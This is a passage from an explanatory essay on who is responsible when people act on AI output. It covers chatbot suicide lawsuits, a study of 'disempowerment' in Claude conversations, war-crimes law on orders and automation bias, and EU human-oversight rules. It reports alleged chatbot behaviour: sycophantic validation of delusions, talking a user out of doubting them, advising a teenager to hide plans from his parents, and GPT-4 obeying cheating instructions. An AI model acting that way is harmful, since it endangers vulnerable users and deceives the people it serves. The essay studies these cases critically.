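Edelson represents both the Raine and the Gavalas families, so similarities between the two complaints may partly reflect how one lawyer builds a case. A lawyer who blames a chatbot's design has a strong reason to quote the messages in which it takes the lead, while the companies have reason to count hotline referrals and leave out what the chatbot wrote between them. Complete transcripts would be much better evidence than either side's selection.

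### How the conversations escalated

All three complaints describe a chatbot that agreed too readily. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a chatbot can learn to agree with a user who is wrong. Madison's lawyers call GPT-4o, the model she used, "excessively sycophantic". The Raines allege that ChatGPT would "continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) quotes the allegation by Gavalas's father that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency".

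Agreement can then grow into a shared story, because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. Once Madison had written that she was a prophet and ChatGPT had agreed, its next reply was more likely to fit that story. She typed in her prophecies, and ChatGPT interpreted them and compiled them into religious texts. These texts may have looked to her like confirmation from a second source, although they were mostly her own ideas.

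Disagreement from a friend or relative could stop someone believing such a story, much as the two rebellious teachers' refusal helped participants disobey in Milgram's laboratory. A man who thinks his father is a spy has lost someone who might have changed his mind. Madison did hear another view in hospital and seems to have partly accepted it, since she told ChatGPT that she feared she was delusional. The chatbot allegedly talked her out of this doubt.

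The steps were also small. Milgram's volunteers raised the shock by 15 volts at a time, and Madison went from emails to friendship, then to prophecy and a dangerous mission, over about six months. But Milgram had fixed every step in advance, while nobody planned Madison's, and she may have proposed many of them herself.

This gradual build-up also makes a count of hotline referrals hard to interpret. A user who sees a crisis number and then gets ten more messages continuing the same story can easily treat the number as an interruption. A hundred referrals would be a strong defence if the chatbot had also stopped going along with the story, but a weak one if it had resumed the story after each referral.

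### Attachment, a shared mission or plain belief

The agentic state fits these cases poorly because no institution backed the instructions. The benefits clerk can tell herself that her department will take responsibility for a stopped payment, but OpenAI and Google did not want their users to die. Madison even feared that OpenAI would try to stop her mission, so she was following the program against what she believed its maker wanted.

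Madison's case is one possible exception. Milgram's theory requires only that a person *sees* an authority as legitimate, and Madison's lawyers say that ChatGPT became "eventually her God", which would make it the highest authority she knew. But the complaint also quotes her as writing, "I have finally found my purpose and am working with you," which sounds as if she saw herself more as a partner than as an instrument.

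Engaged followership explains her words better. She and Gavalas each allegedly shared a mission with the chatbot that they considered noble, and Gavalas was supposed to free the companion he loved. Both had been told they were special, which gave them a reason to take risks nobody else would.

The theory still has to be extended to cover chatbots, because a chatbot has no cause of its own. According to her lawyers, Madison already wanted to fix broken institutions and stand up for the vulnerable, and ChatGPT presented this as her destiny. In Haslam and Reicher's account, leaders win people over by standing for "us". A program can have the same effect by repeating one person's hopes back to them, which makes it hard to tell whether the person or the program is leading.

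Adam Raine's case points to *attachment* rather than identification with a mission. Attachment is a bond with a particular companion that a person wants to keep. The two often occur together but can lead people to act differently. If a chatbot abandons a cause, a user who identifies with the cause is likely to object, but a user who is attached to the chatbot may accept the change to save the relationship. An attached user may also start to give the chatbot's opinion more weight than a brother's or a parent's.

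Experiments offer only mixed support for the idea that attachment makes people more likely to comply. People who felt closer to ChatGPT said they were more willing to follow its rule, but in Le and Caspar's study, closeness to the experimenter made no difference to how often people refused. Those participants had known the experimenter for about an hour. Months of daily conversation may create a much stronger bond, but no ethics committee would let researchers test its effect with harmful instructions.

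Reliance probably played a large part as well. If Madison believed that she would be resurrected, and Gavalas that his mind would survive his body, then neither saw death as final, and they needed neither an order nor a bond with the chatbot to act on that belief. But reliance doesn't explain why failure made so little difference to Gavalas. He went to the airport and the mission failed, which should have made him doubt the chatbot, but by his father's account he followed it further within a day or so. Perhaps he was too attached to doubt it, or perhaps the story already explained the failure, as stories about hidden enemies usually do.

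The confrontation account explains little here, because a user can leave without saying anything. An attached user might dread disappointing the chatbot, but nothing in the three complaints suggests that this made anyone continue.

### Illness and earlier intentions

These explanations all assume that the chatbot made a difference, but illness or an earlier plan could have led to the same deaths without it. Adam Raine was struggling with depression, and Madison had confided her mental health problems to ChatGPT. Her lawyers say ChatGPT caused her psychotic break in April 2025. But a developing psychosis could also have produced the religious conversations and her death, in which case ChatGPT was just where she wrote down her delusions.

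Counting deaths doesn't help much. McHugh cites a public database that lists 19 deaths connected to AI between January 2025 and July 2026. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, so among 100 million chatbot users about

100,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 9,000

would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect at all. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot about it. Equally, 19 known cases could be a small part of the true number, since most families never read the conversations.

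The order of events within a conversation is more informative. If the user always brought up the next step and the chatbot only agreed, illness or prior intent may explain most of what happened, though the agreement could still have done harm. If the chatbot introduced steps that the user had not thought of, illness and prior intent don't explain those steps. Gavalas's alleged missions would be strong evidence that a chatbot did this if the logs show that Gemini came up with them.

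Edelson told McHugh that chatbots pushed people into things "that they would not have otherwise done". The best support is Adam Raine's message about his parents, which shows that at least part of him wanted someone to stop him. Prior intent can explain why he had a plan, but not why he gave up this attempt to be found right after ChatGPT allegedly advised him to. OpenAI could answer that he was ambivalent and might have changed his mind anyway.

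A chatbot and an illness can also both be causes. Encouragement that would not affect a healthy person can be enough to harm someone who is already close to a crisis, and such people may also be the most likely to spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. McHugh notes reports of psychosis and suicide in people with no known history of depression or suicidal thoughts. These cases would be the hardest to attribute to illness alone, although anyone having a first psychotic episode has no history of psychosis.

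### What happens in ordinary conversations

Lawsuits concern the worst outcomes. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for milder versions of the same patterns in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. To protect users' privacy, they used language models to classify the conversations by "disempowerment potential", a risk that Claude would distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values.

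| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | Confirming a user's theory that others are plotting against them |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | Ruling that the user's partner is toxic |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | Scripting a message to a partner that the user sends word for word |

Mild potential was far more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. But a service with ten million conversations a day would still have about 1,700 with severe potential to distort what people do.

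The team also looked for features that tend to go with these patterns. They found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and strong attachment to Claude in about one in 1,200. Users treated Claude as an authority to submit to in only about one in 3,900, roughly a third as often as they showed strong attachment. This difference fits the lawsuits, but it does not show that attached users are more likely to act on what Claude writes.

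Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's judgement or sent messages it had written. Some of these users wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition, or blamed Claude for making them do something stupid. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations highly.

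That difference matters because someone who sends a bad message to a partner soon sees the result, whereas someone who has accepted a conspiracy theory may see every later event as proof of it. It also means that developers who train on users' ratings could reward the most damaging replies.

The study measures the risk of disempowerment, and the team could rarely see what users did after a conversation. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Rates for other chatbots could be higher or lower. The team also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether Claude, its users or their topics had changed.

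### Protected speech or a defective product

The American lawsuits depend partly on whether the law treats a chatbot's output as a product or as speech. A manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective design even if it meant no harm, but the First Amendment protects most speech from such claims, including books and songs that some people find dangerous. OpenAI and other companies have argued that it protects their products too.

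The closest precedent is a lawsuit over *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993, James Perry followed at least 20 of the book's instructions when he murdered an eight-year-old boy, his mother and his nurse. The boy's father had hired Perry to get at a trust fund of nearly $2 million. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder, and in 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not block the suit. Paladin later settled for an undisclosed sum, which created no further precedent.

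McHugh points out that a chatbot can talk with its users and adapt to them, which the manual could not do. In that respect, the families suing OpenAI and Google have a stronger case than Paladin's opponents did. Their case is weaker in another respect, because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the 1997 ruling, that it intended to help murderers, and no chatbot company will concede anything like that.

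Edelson's favourite comparison is also weak on intent. He cites Michelle Carter, whom a Massachusetts court sentenced to 15 months in prison in 2017 for urging her boyfriend to kill himself. He argues that if a person can be liable for such messages, so can a company. But Carter meant what she wrote, and Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent, which AI cannot have at this point. The families therefore rely mainly on product liability and negligence claims, which don't require proof that anyone intended the harm.

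Eugene Volokh, a scholar of constitutional law, defends the companies' position by appealing to users' rights. He argues that the First Amendment also protects the right to *receive* information, as the Supreme Court held in 1965 when it stopped the post office from holding back foreign political mail. He fears that liability would interfere with people who want to use chatbots for legitimate purposes. The argument is strongest for a chatbot that answers factual questions and much weaker for one that tells a boy to hide his plans from his parents.

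The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, in Florida. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free-speech organisation that calls her analysis cursory. Futurism quotes Conway's complaint that the defendant companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

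Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Conway let most of the suit continue, including the wrongful death claim. The companies could have raised the free-speech defence again with more evidence, so her ruling was narrower than the rejection that commentators, including McHugh, often describe. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle this and several similar suits, so no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning.

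Judges have since ruled cautiously in related disputes. In February 2026, an appeals court ruled against Defense Distributed, which had published computer code for 3D-printed guns. Judge Cheryl Ann Krause rejected "a blanket protection because 'code is speech'" but left open the possibility that some gun code might be protected. In July, Judge Adams ruled on a suit against Google over its AI, brought by a man named Starbuck. According to Claims Journal (2026), she identified several new legal questions but did not resolve them. One was Starbuck's claim that Google had deliberately biased its model against him. He said he had learned this from the chatbot.

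The suits against OpenAI may lead to a clearer answer about who is responsible. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California brought a group of them together in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so one judge can now decide the questions they share. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that the central question is whether AI models are "more like libraries with information or more like active advisors". She expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product.

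That test could favour the Raines. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, a fix was available, and a court could find the design defective without ruling on whether any particular sentence was protected speech. The companies can reply that every such fix changes what a chatbot may write, which raises the First Amendment question again. The Raines would also have to show that a crude filter would not cut off people who talk to a chatbot about suicide because they want help.

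## Who is responsible when the instruction came from a machine

The families suing OpenAI and Google want the companies to pay for what their chatbots wrote. At naviHealth and Central Command, the harm came through staff who could in principle have refused to act on the program's output. Courts have long dealt with people in that position, though the instructions used to come from another person.

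### Superior orders

At the Nuremberg trial of 1945 and 1946, leading Nazis pleaded that they had only carried out orders. The tribunal's charter ruled this out as a defence, but judges could consider it when setting the punishment. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, restated the rule as Principle IV, under which a person who acted on an order remains responsible, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The Commission took the idea of moral choice from the tribunal's judgment, as Cassese explains in *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*.

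The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. Under its Article 33, an order excuses someone who committed a crime only if three conditions hold:

- the person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order;
- the person did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the superior orders defence matters mainly for war crimes. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office, describes the provision as a compromise. Some states wanted no such defence. Others, chiefly the United States, argued that soldiers have to obey quickly and often cannot judge an order's legality in battle.

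The Court first discussed Article 33 in its judgment on Al Hassan, a member of an armed group that had set up its own government in Timbuktu. The judges dismissed his plea for lack of support. They also wrote that the defence covers only people who commit a crime themselves, not those who assist. Langmack thinks this is a mistake, because someone who organises supplies from a distant command centre may be even less able to judge what the order is for. If the judges are right, an analyst who helped prepare an unlawful strike could be left without the defence even where the officer who fired had it.

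A computer program is not a "superior" in this sense, because no law obliges anyone to obey it. The Al Hassan judgment gives a defendant a little room to argue otherwise, since the judges implicitly accepted that orders from an unrecognised government can count. According to Langmack, what matters to the individual is being in a hierarchy and facing punishment for disobedience. But programs don't punish anyone, and at naviHealth human managers enforced the forecast. The plea therefore has to rest on the person who required staff to use the program.

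The result then depends on what that person ordered. "Strike the sites on this list" is not manifestly unlawful, and an officer who knew nothing more might meet all three conditions. An officer who had noticed a playground in the imagery would probably fail the second. If commanders had told staff that the software only made recommendations, they had not ordered staff to follow it, so the first condition fails. An institution that insists its software is advisory may protect itself, but it also deprives its staff of the plea.

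Lawyers disagree about why an order should excuse anyone. Vallini (2026) argues that the rule's different historical versions share one rationale, that compliance with an order can excuse in itself. On this view, advice from a machine gives no excuse, because nobody has to comply with advice. The states that opposed Article 33 thought an order should matter only when it amounted to duress or necessity, or led the person into a relevant mistake. On their view, it makes little difference whether a false report came from a superior officer or a machine.

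Duress would rarely be a successful defense for the people in these cases. The Rome Statute requires a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, and the threat of losing a job does not meet that standard.

### Honest mistakes

Mistake of fact is a better defence for someone who trusted a machine. It excuses a person whose error means they lacked the state of mind the crime requires. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) starts from an accident in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British military aircraft as an Iraqi missile. The operators had about a minute to decide and could have overridden the system, but they fired, killing the aircraft's two crew members.

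Coco asks what would have happened if the plane the operators attacked had been civilian. To convict them of intentionally attacking civilians, the International Criminal Court would have to find that they knew civilians were there. If they believed the machine, they did not know this. Their mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may infer from an absurd mistake that the accused is lying. Automation bias can therefore be a complete defence to this charge.

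Other courts have used less demanding standards. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means foreseeing a possible result and going ahead anyway. National laws can also punish negligence, which is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

| Standard | Operator had no reason to doubt the machine | Operator should have doubted it but didn't | Operator suspected an error and went ahead |
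|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence | Not guilty | Can be guilty | Guilty |

The choice of standard could decide a case like Minab, where the UN mission accused the military of recklessness, not of knowingly attacking children. It would also matter for the Israeli officers who said they knew Lavender was wrong about one man in ten.

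Criminal law excuses people more readily for relying on a machine than for obeying an order. A soldier who doubts an order but carries it out must meet the three conditions of Article 33 to be excused, while one who never doubted the machine may not need to. An army that wanted to protect its staff from prosecution would therefore have a reason to keep them trusting the machine.

### Command responsibility

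Superiors can be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor committed. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

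*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that courts should treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would then have to ensure that a system was properly designed and tested, monitor its performance, and step in when it went wrong. Negligence would be enough to convict a commander who should have known that the system was producing unlawful targets. Scharf and Bazzy would extend this liability to operators, procurement officers and developers, who in their view each exercise a kind of command over the system.

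The proposal would cover people whom mistake of fact now protects. But on the orthodox view, as Coco explains, subordinates must be natural persons, and a superior is responsible only if a subordinate committed a crime. The requirement of a crime also makes it difficult to prosecute the commander of human operators, because an operator who approved a target by honest mistake may not have committed one. The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that for this purpose a "crime" need only be a forbidden act, whoever or whatever performs it. According to Coco, practice and case law do not yet support their approach.

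Calling a developer a commander stretches the doctrine further. A commander can discipline troops or call off an attack, but a developer may have no control over the software once the army has it.

A court could analyze one of Scharf and Bazzy's own examples without the concept of digital subordinates. An Israeli AI system estimated the location of a Hamas leader named Biari by intercepting his calls. Commanders approved a strike despite warnings inside the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. The commanders knew about the buildings regardless of what the AI contributed, so a court could ask whether they knew the harm to civilians would be excessive.

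### Could nobody be responsible?

Some philosophers think the problem extends beyond the wording of criminal statutes. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) says that a person using a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets a house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. A machine that learns, however, can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator that has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it.

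The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. When a learning machine does harm, neither its maker nor its user could predict or control what it did.
3. The machine cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies this to weapons that choose their own targets, and adds a moral requirement. A war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to answer for them. Sparrow sees a version of the problem even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have to rely on a display where a computer has marked each object as friend or foe. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot can be blamed.

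Each premise can be disputed. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that people can accept responsibility in advance for what a machine will do, in exchange for a prestigious office. This could work for a general, who gets rank and power, but it would be unfair to ask the same of a case manager with 27 patients. The proposal also explains why someone should answer for a harm better than it explains why anyone should think badly of them.

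The claim that nobody has control is weaker. Anyone who tests a benefits office's program on old files can estimate how many families it will wrongly flag, even though nobody at the office can predict which ones. In Matthias's own example, the designers of a program that diagnoses lung cancer made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would frighten more healthy people. That was a deliberate choice, and so is a clinic's decision to use the program. Control can also be spread over many people. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

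Sparrow anticipates part of this reply, that an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss and remains responsible for them. He answers that a weapon that really chose its own targets would be more than an inaccurate shell, so at some point it would be unfair to blame the officer. This answer is somewhat persuasive for fully autonomous weapons, but much less so for nH Predict or Maven, which produced forecasts and recommendations that people then turned into decisions.

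The premise that a machine cannot be held responsible looks safer. Sparrow argues that holding something responsible makes sense only if one can punish it, and that punishment requires a being that can suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* examines the objection that there would be no one to punish, and as its title suggests, some philosophers think a robot might be a fit subject for punishment. Verdicchio and Perin (*When Doctors and AI Interact*, 2022) argue that an AI system lacks the self-awareness to regard an act as its own. People can suspend, reprogram or destroy it to prevent further harm, but this does not amount to blaming it. They also cite the practical worry that blaming the machine takes responsibility away from the humans who built and used it.

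Even if some harms do leave nobody responsible, this may not be unique to machines. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller points out that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a war crime, and he argues that autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen this accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes his view. His test is sensible, but autonomous weapons could fail it because a flawed program can repeat the same mistake across a thousand targets, while a soldier's mistake usually affects one place.

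*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that a state always keeps responsibility for autonomous weapons through the commander who authorises their use. State responsibility can give victims a claim to compensation, but it doesn't put anyone on trial.

When nobody can find the person responsible, it is also easy to conclude that no one is. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to reconstruct what went wrong. Better records would solve that problem. For systems that only recommend, most apparent gaps in moral responsibility are probably cases where someone is responsible but hard to identify, but the gap in criminal law is real because an honest mistake can clear both the operator and the commander.

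### Blame for the nearest person

Elish worries about the opposite mistake, in which the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure that he or she could hardly control. Elish argues that the operator can act like a car's crumple zone, which collapses to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the system and its makers. Sparrow also warns that armies may hold personnel responsible for decisions that a machine made.

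The Patriot crew could easily have ended up in this position. The army had not trained them properly and they had about a minute to decide, but they are the obvious people to blame because they fired. Investigators who stopped at the crew would learn little about why the accident happened. The two worries can also apply to the same event, because an operator may get too much blame while the people who chose the system get none.

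When asked, people seem ready to assign some blame to a machine. In the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants held an AI adviser about as responsible as a human one. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more when they think it has more of a mind, so a company that gives its product a name and a friendly voice may draw blame away from itself. But Leib's scale ran only from "I" to "the advisor", so it could not measure how much responsibility participants would have assigned to an employer who supplied the adviser or the developer who built it.

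In real disputes, the people involved tend to blame someone else. The naviHealth case manager pointed to the physician, families blamed the case manager, and Palantir pointed to the military's data after Minab. These reactions depended on who was within reach and who had something to lose, so they are a poor guide to who deserved the blame.

### Why a cause is not yet an excuse

The agentic state and engaged followership are both explanations of why people comply, but it is tempting to draw moral conclusions from them. A willing follower seems to deserve more blame than someone who acts as a passive instrument, who seems to deserve pity.

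Every action has causes, including admirable ones, so having a cause is not enough to excuse an action. The cause must do something more specific, such as keep the person from knowing the facts or from responding to reasons. Verdicchio and Perin defend *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even though factors outside their control shaped it. They add that legal penalties would be pointless if outside factors did not influence people, since the threat of a penalty is itself an outside factor.

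There is little evidence that the agentic state takes away people's ability to refuse. Milgram's volunteers were most likely to refuse when the learner first asked to leave, so many of them could still respond to a good reason. In the brain-scanner experiment with officer cadets, people who might otherwise have obeyed throughout began to refuse once the researchers told them they could. If one sentence of permission is enough, they were able to refuse all along. This falls far short of the Rome Statute's standard, which excuses a mental illness only when it *destroys* a person's capacity to understand or control their conduct.

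Suppose, though, that the agentic state did weaken self-control. Milgram thought that people usually enter an authority's domain by choice, and the law does not always excuse incapacity that people bring on themselves. Someone who gets drunk knowing that he is likely to commit a crime while drunk, for example, cannot use the drunkenness as an excuse. A person who joined an organisation knowing what it would ask for is in a similar position, unlike a conscript or a nurse who learned of the length-of-stay target only after she was hired.

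Identifying with a cause doesn't always add to blame. Haslam and Reicher want people who harm others for a cause they believe in to be judged as willing participants, because such people have made the harm more fully their own. But beliefs can rest on bad information. A case manager who sincerely thought that patients recover better at home may deserve less blame than a colleague who knew a patient needed a longer stay and kept quiet. A chatbot user in a psychotic episode can be wholly committed to a mission but barely responsible for it.

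Under the Rome Statute, someone who intentionally contributes to a group's crime is liable if he either wanted to further its criminal purpose or knew what the group intended. An indifferent helper is therefore as guilty as an enthusiastic one. When enthusiasts deserve more blame, it is usually because they do more. Eichmann, for example, worked out details that nobody had ordered, and he was responsible for them regardless of how he felt about them.

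### Vague goals

People who give instructions can also distance themselves from the harm. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the first two, participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a program to report them in one of three ways.

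| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The drop is very large, but the dial's seven settings exaggerate it somewhat. If only the accuracy end counted as honest, someone who chose at random would look honest about 14 percent of the time. But random choice would not explain the results at the other end, where between a third and a half of participants who set a goal cheated to the fullest extent, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*.

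A later experiment suggests that the vagueness of an instruction matters more than whether it goes to a machine. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not reliably ask the model to cheat more than the human. Managers can therefore probably distance themselves just as much by giving their staff a target and leaving them to work out how to meet it, as naviHealth did.

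Being vague may make people feel less dishonest, but it hardly reduces their responsibility if they know what will happen. The researchers showed the sets of training data to a separate group, and most of them correctly predicted how a program trained on each set would behave. Participants who picked the dishonest data could presumably have predicted this too.

Who receives the instruction also matters. When asked to cheat fully in the die-roll task, human agents complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 93 percent. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, the rates were 26 and 61 percent. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may refuse more often. But a manager who replaces reluctant staff with a compliant program removes people who might have refused, and should carry more of the responsibility for what happens next.

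### Three hundred files a day

Return to the clerk at the benefits office. Suppose the program flags 300 files a day and she has 90 seconds for each. That makes 27,000 seconds, or seven and a half hours, which is her whole working day. Suppose also that one flag in ten is wrong, that she catches a fifth of the wrong ones in 90 seconds, and that she would catch nine tenths of them in ten minutes. She has three ways to spend the day:

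- If she gives every file 90 seconds, she catches six of the 30 wrong flags and stops payments to 24 families by mistake.
- If she gives 45 files ten minutes each and approves the other 255 unread, she wrongly stops about 26.
- If she checks 45 files properly and leaves the rest undecided, she wrongly stops fewer than one a day, but misses her quota by 255 files.

Careful work within the quota doesn't help the families. All she can really do is refuse the quota, which could get her fired. The employer could fix most of the problem by allowing more time.

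One way to divide responsibility is to score each party on the two conditions in Matthias's argument, knowledge and control. A party gets 2 points for knowledge if it knew that many flags were wrong, 1 if it could have found out, and 0 otherwise. It gets 3 points for control if it could have prevented most of the mistakes with reasonable effort, and 1 if that would have taken great effort or if it had little influence. Multiplying the two scores gives 0 to any party that could not have known.

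The clerk scores 1 for control and the employer scores 3. In the first four rows below, the developer knows the error rate and has printed it in a manual. The developer scores 2 for knowledge, but only 1 for control because the employer decides how to use the program. In the first three rows, the employer has not read the manual.

| Situation | Points for clerk, employer, developer | Shares (rounded) |
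|---|---|---|
| Clerk doubts the flags but goes along | 2, 3, 2 | 29%, 43%, 29% |
| Clerk trusts the program and overlooks papers that contradict it | 1, 3, 2 | 17%, 50%, 33% |
| Clerk trusts the program and has no reason to doubt it | 0, 3, 2 | 0%, 60%, 40% |
| Clerk doubts the flags, and the employer knows the error rate | 2, 6, 2 | 20%, 60%, 20% |
| Clerk doubts the flags, and the developer lied to the employer about errors | 2, 0, 6 | 25%, 0%, 75% |

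The exact percentages depend on an arbitrary scale, but the direction of each difference is more reliable. In the first row, a clerk who doubts the flags gets the same score whether she goes along because she feels bound to obey, believes in the campaign against fraud, or dreads an argument with her supervisor. Trust in the program changes her score because it changes what she knows. Belief in the campaign would add to her responsibility if it led her to reopen older claims, which neither the program nor the quota required.

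When the employer learns the error rate, its score doubles and the clerk's stays the same, even though her share falls from 29 to 20 percent. Shares are useful for dividing a bill but misleading as a measure of blame, because one person's guilt doesn't shrink when someone else is guilty too. The clerk can also change the employer's position by reporting the wrong flags, since her managers can then no longer plead ignorance.

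Courts are also likely to consider what people knew. Experts cited in The Star's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* (2026) thought that AI companies would clearly be responsible if executives understood the predicted risks of their models. But a rule based only on knowledge rewards employers and developers who avoid finding out, so failing to ask earns a point in the table.

*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to treat AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated animals, according to how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Responsibility would then depend less on who knew what. A harmless system with an owner is like a Pomeranian, and a dangerous one with an owner is like a pit bull. Systems without owners are like foxes if the risk is low and wolves if it is high.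 A program that can cut off a family's income would probably be a pit bull, so the benefits office might have to compensate the families even if the developer had lied to it. The office could then try to recover the money from the developer.

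## How human oversight should be designed

A benefits office can ask a clerk to check the cases a program flags, but give her only 90 seconds per file and a supervisor who questions her whenever she rejects a flag. Two European Union laws are meant to make such checks more than a formality. The AI Act sets out what a human overseer of a high-risk AI system must be able to do, and the Platform Work Directive protects overseers from punishment for doing their job.

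### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The overseer's powers appear in Article 14 of the Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build these systems so that the people who oversee them can

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong;
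- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the law also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

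The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects an overseer from dismissal. One could argue that "support" includes enough time, but a court would have to agree.

Laws seldom name a psychological bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of doing so. One difficulty is that a developer can warn about automation bias in a manual, but the employer decides how many files a clerk must process.

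These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that came into force six days earlier. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments also relaxed employers' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. They now only have to take measures to support such learning, although Article 26 will still require training for overseers.

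Systems already in use have even longer to comply. According to a guide by SAIG, they are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installed its fraud program in 2026 might have almost four years before Article 14 applied to it.

### Protection for people who override

The Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use software to assign work, set pay and close accounts. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps like these, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

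Article 10 of the EU directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions. These staff must have the authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account. Workers can also demand an explanation, speak to a contact person and request a review, and the platform must respond to that request within two weeks.

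naviHealth's case managers had no comparable protection that they could rely on. But even this rule has a weak point. An employer can set a target that overseers miss whenever they override too often, then discipline them for missing the target. The directive makes it easier for couriers and drivers to challenge a dismissal, because once they show facts that suggest retaliation, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. That provision covers people who perform platform work, which an overseer at head office usually does not.

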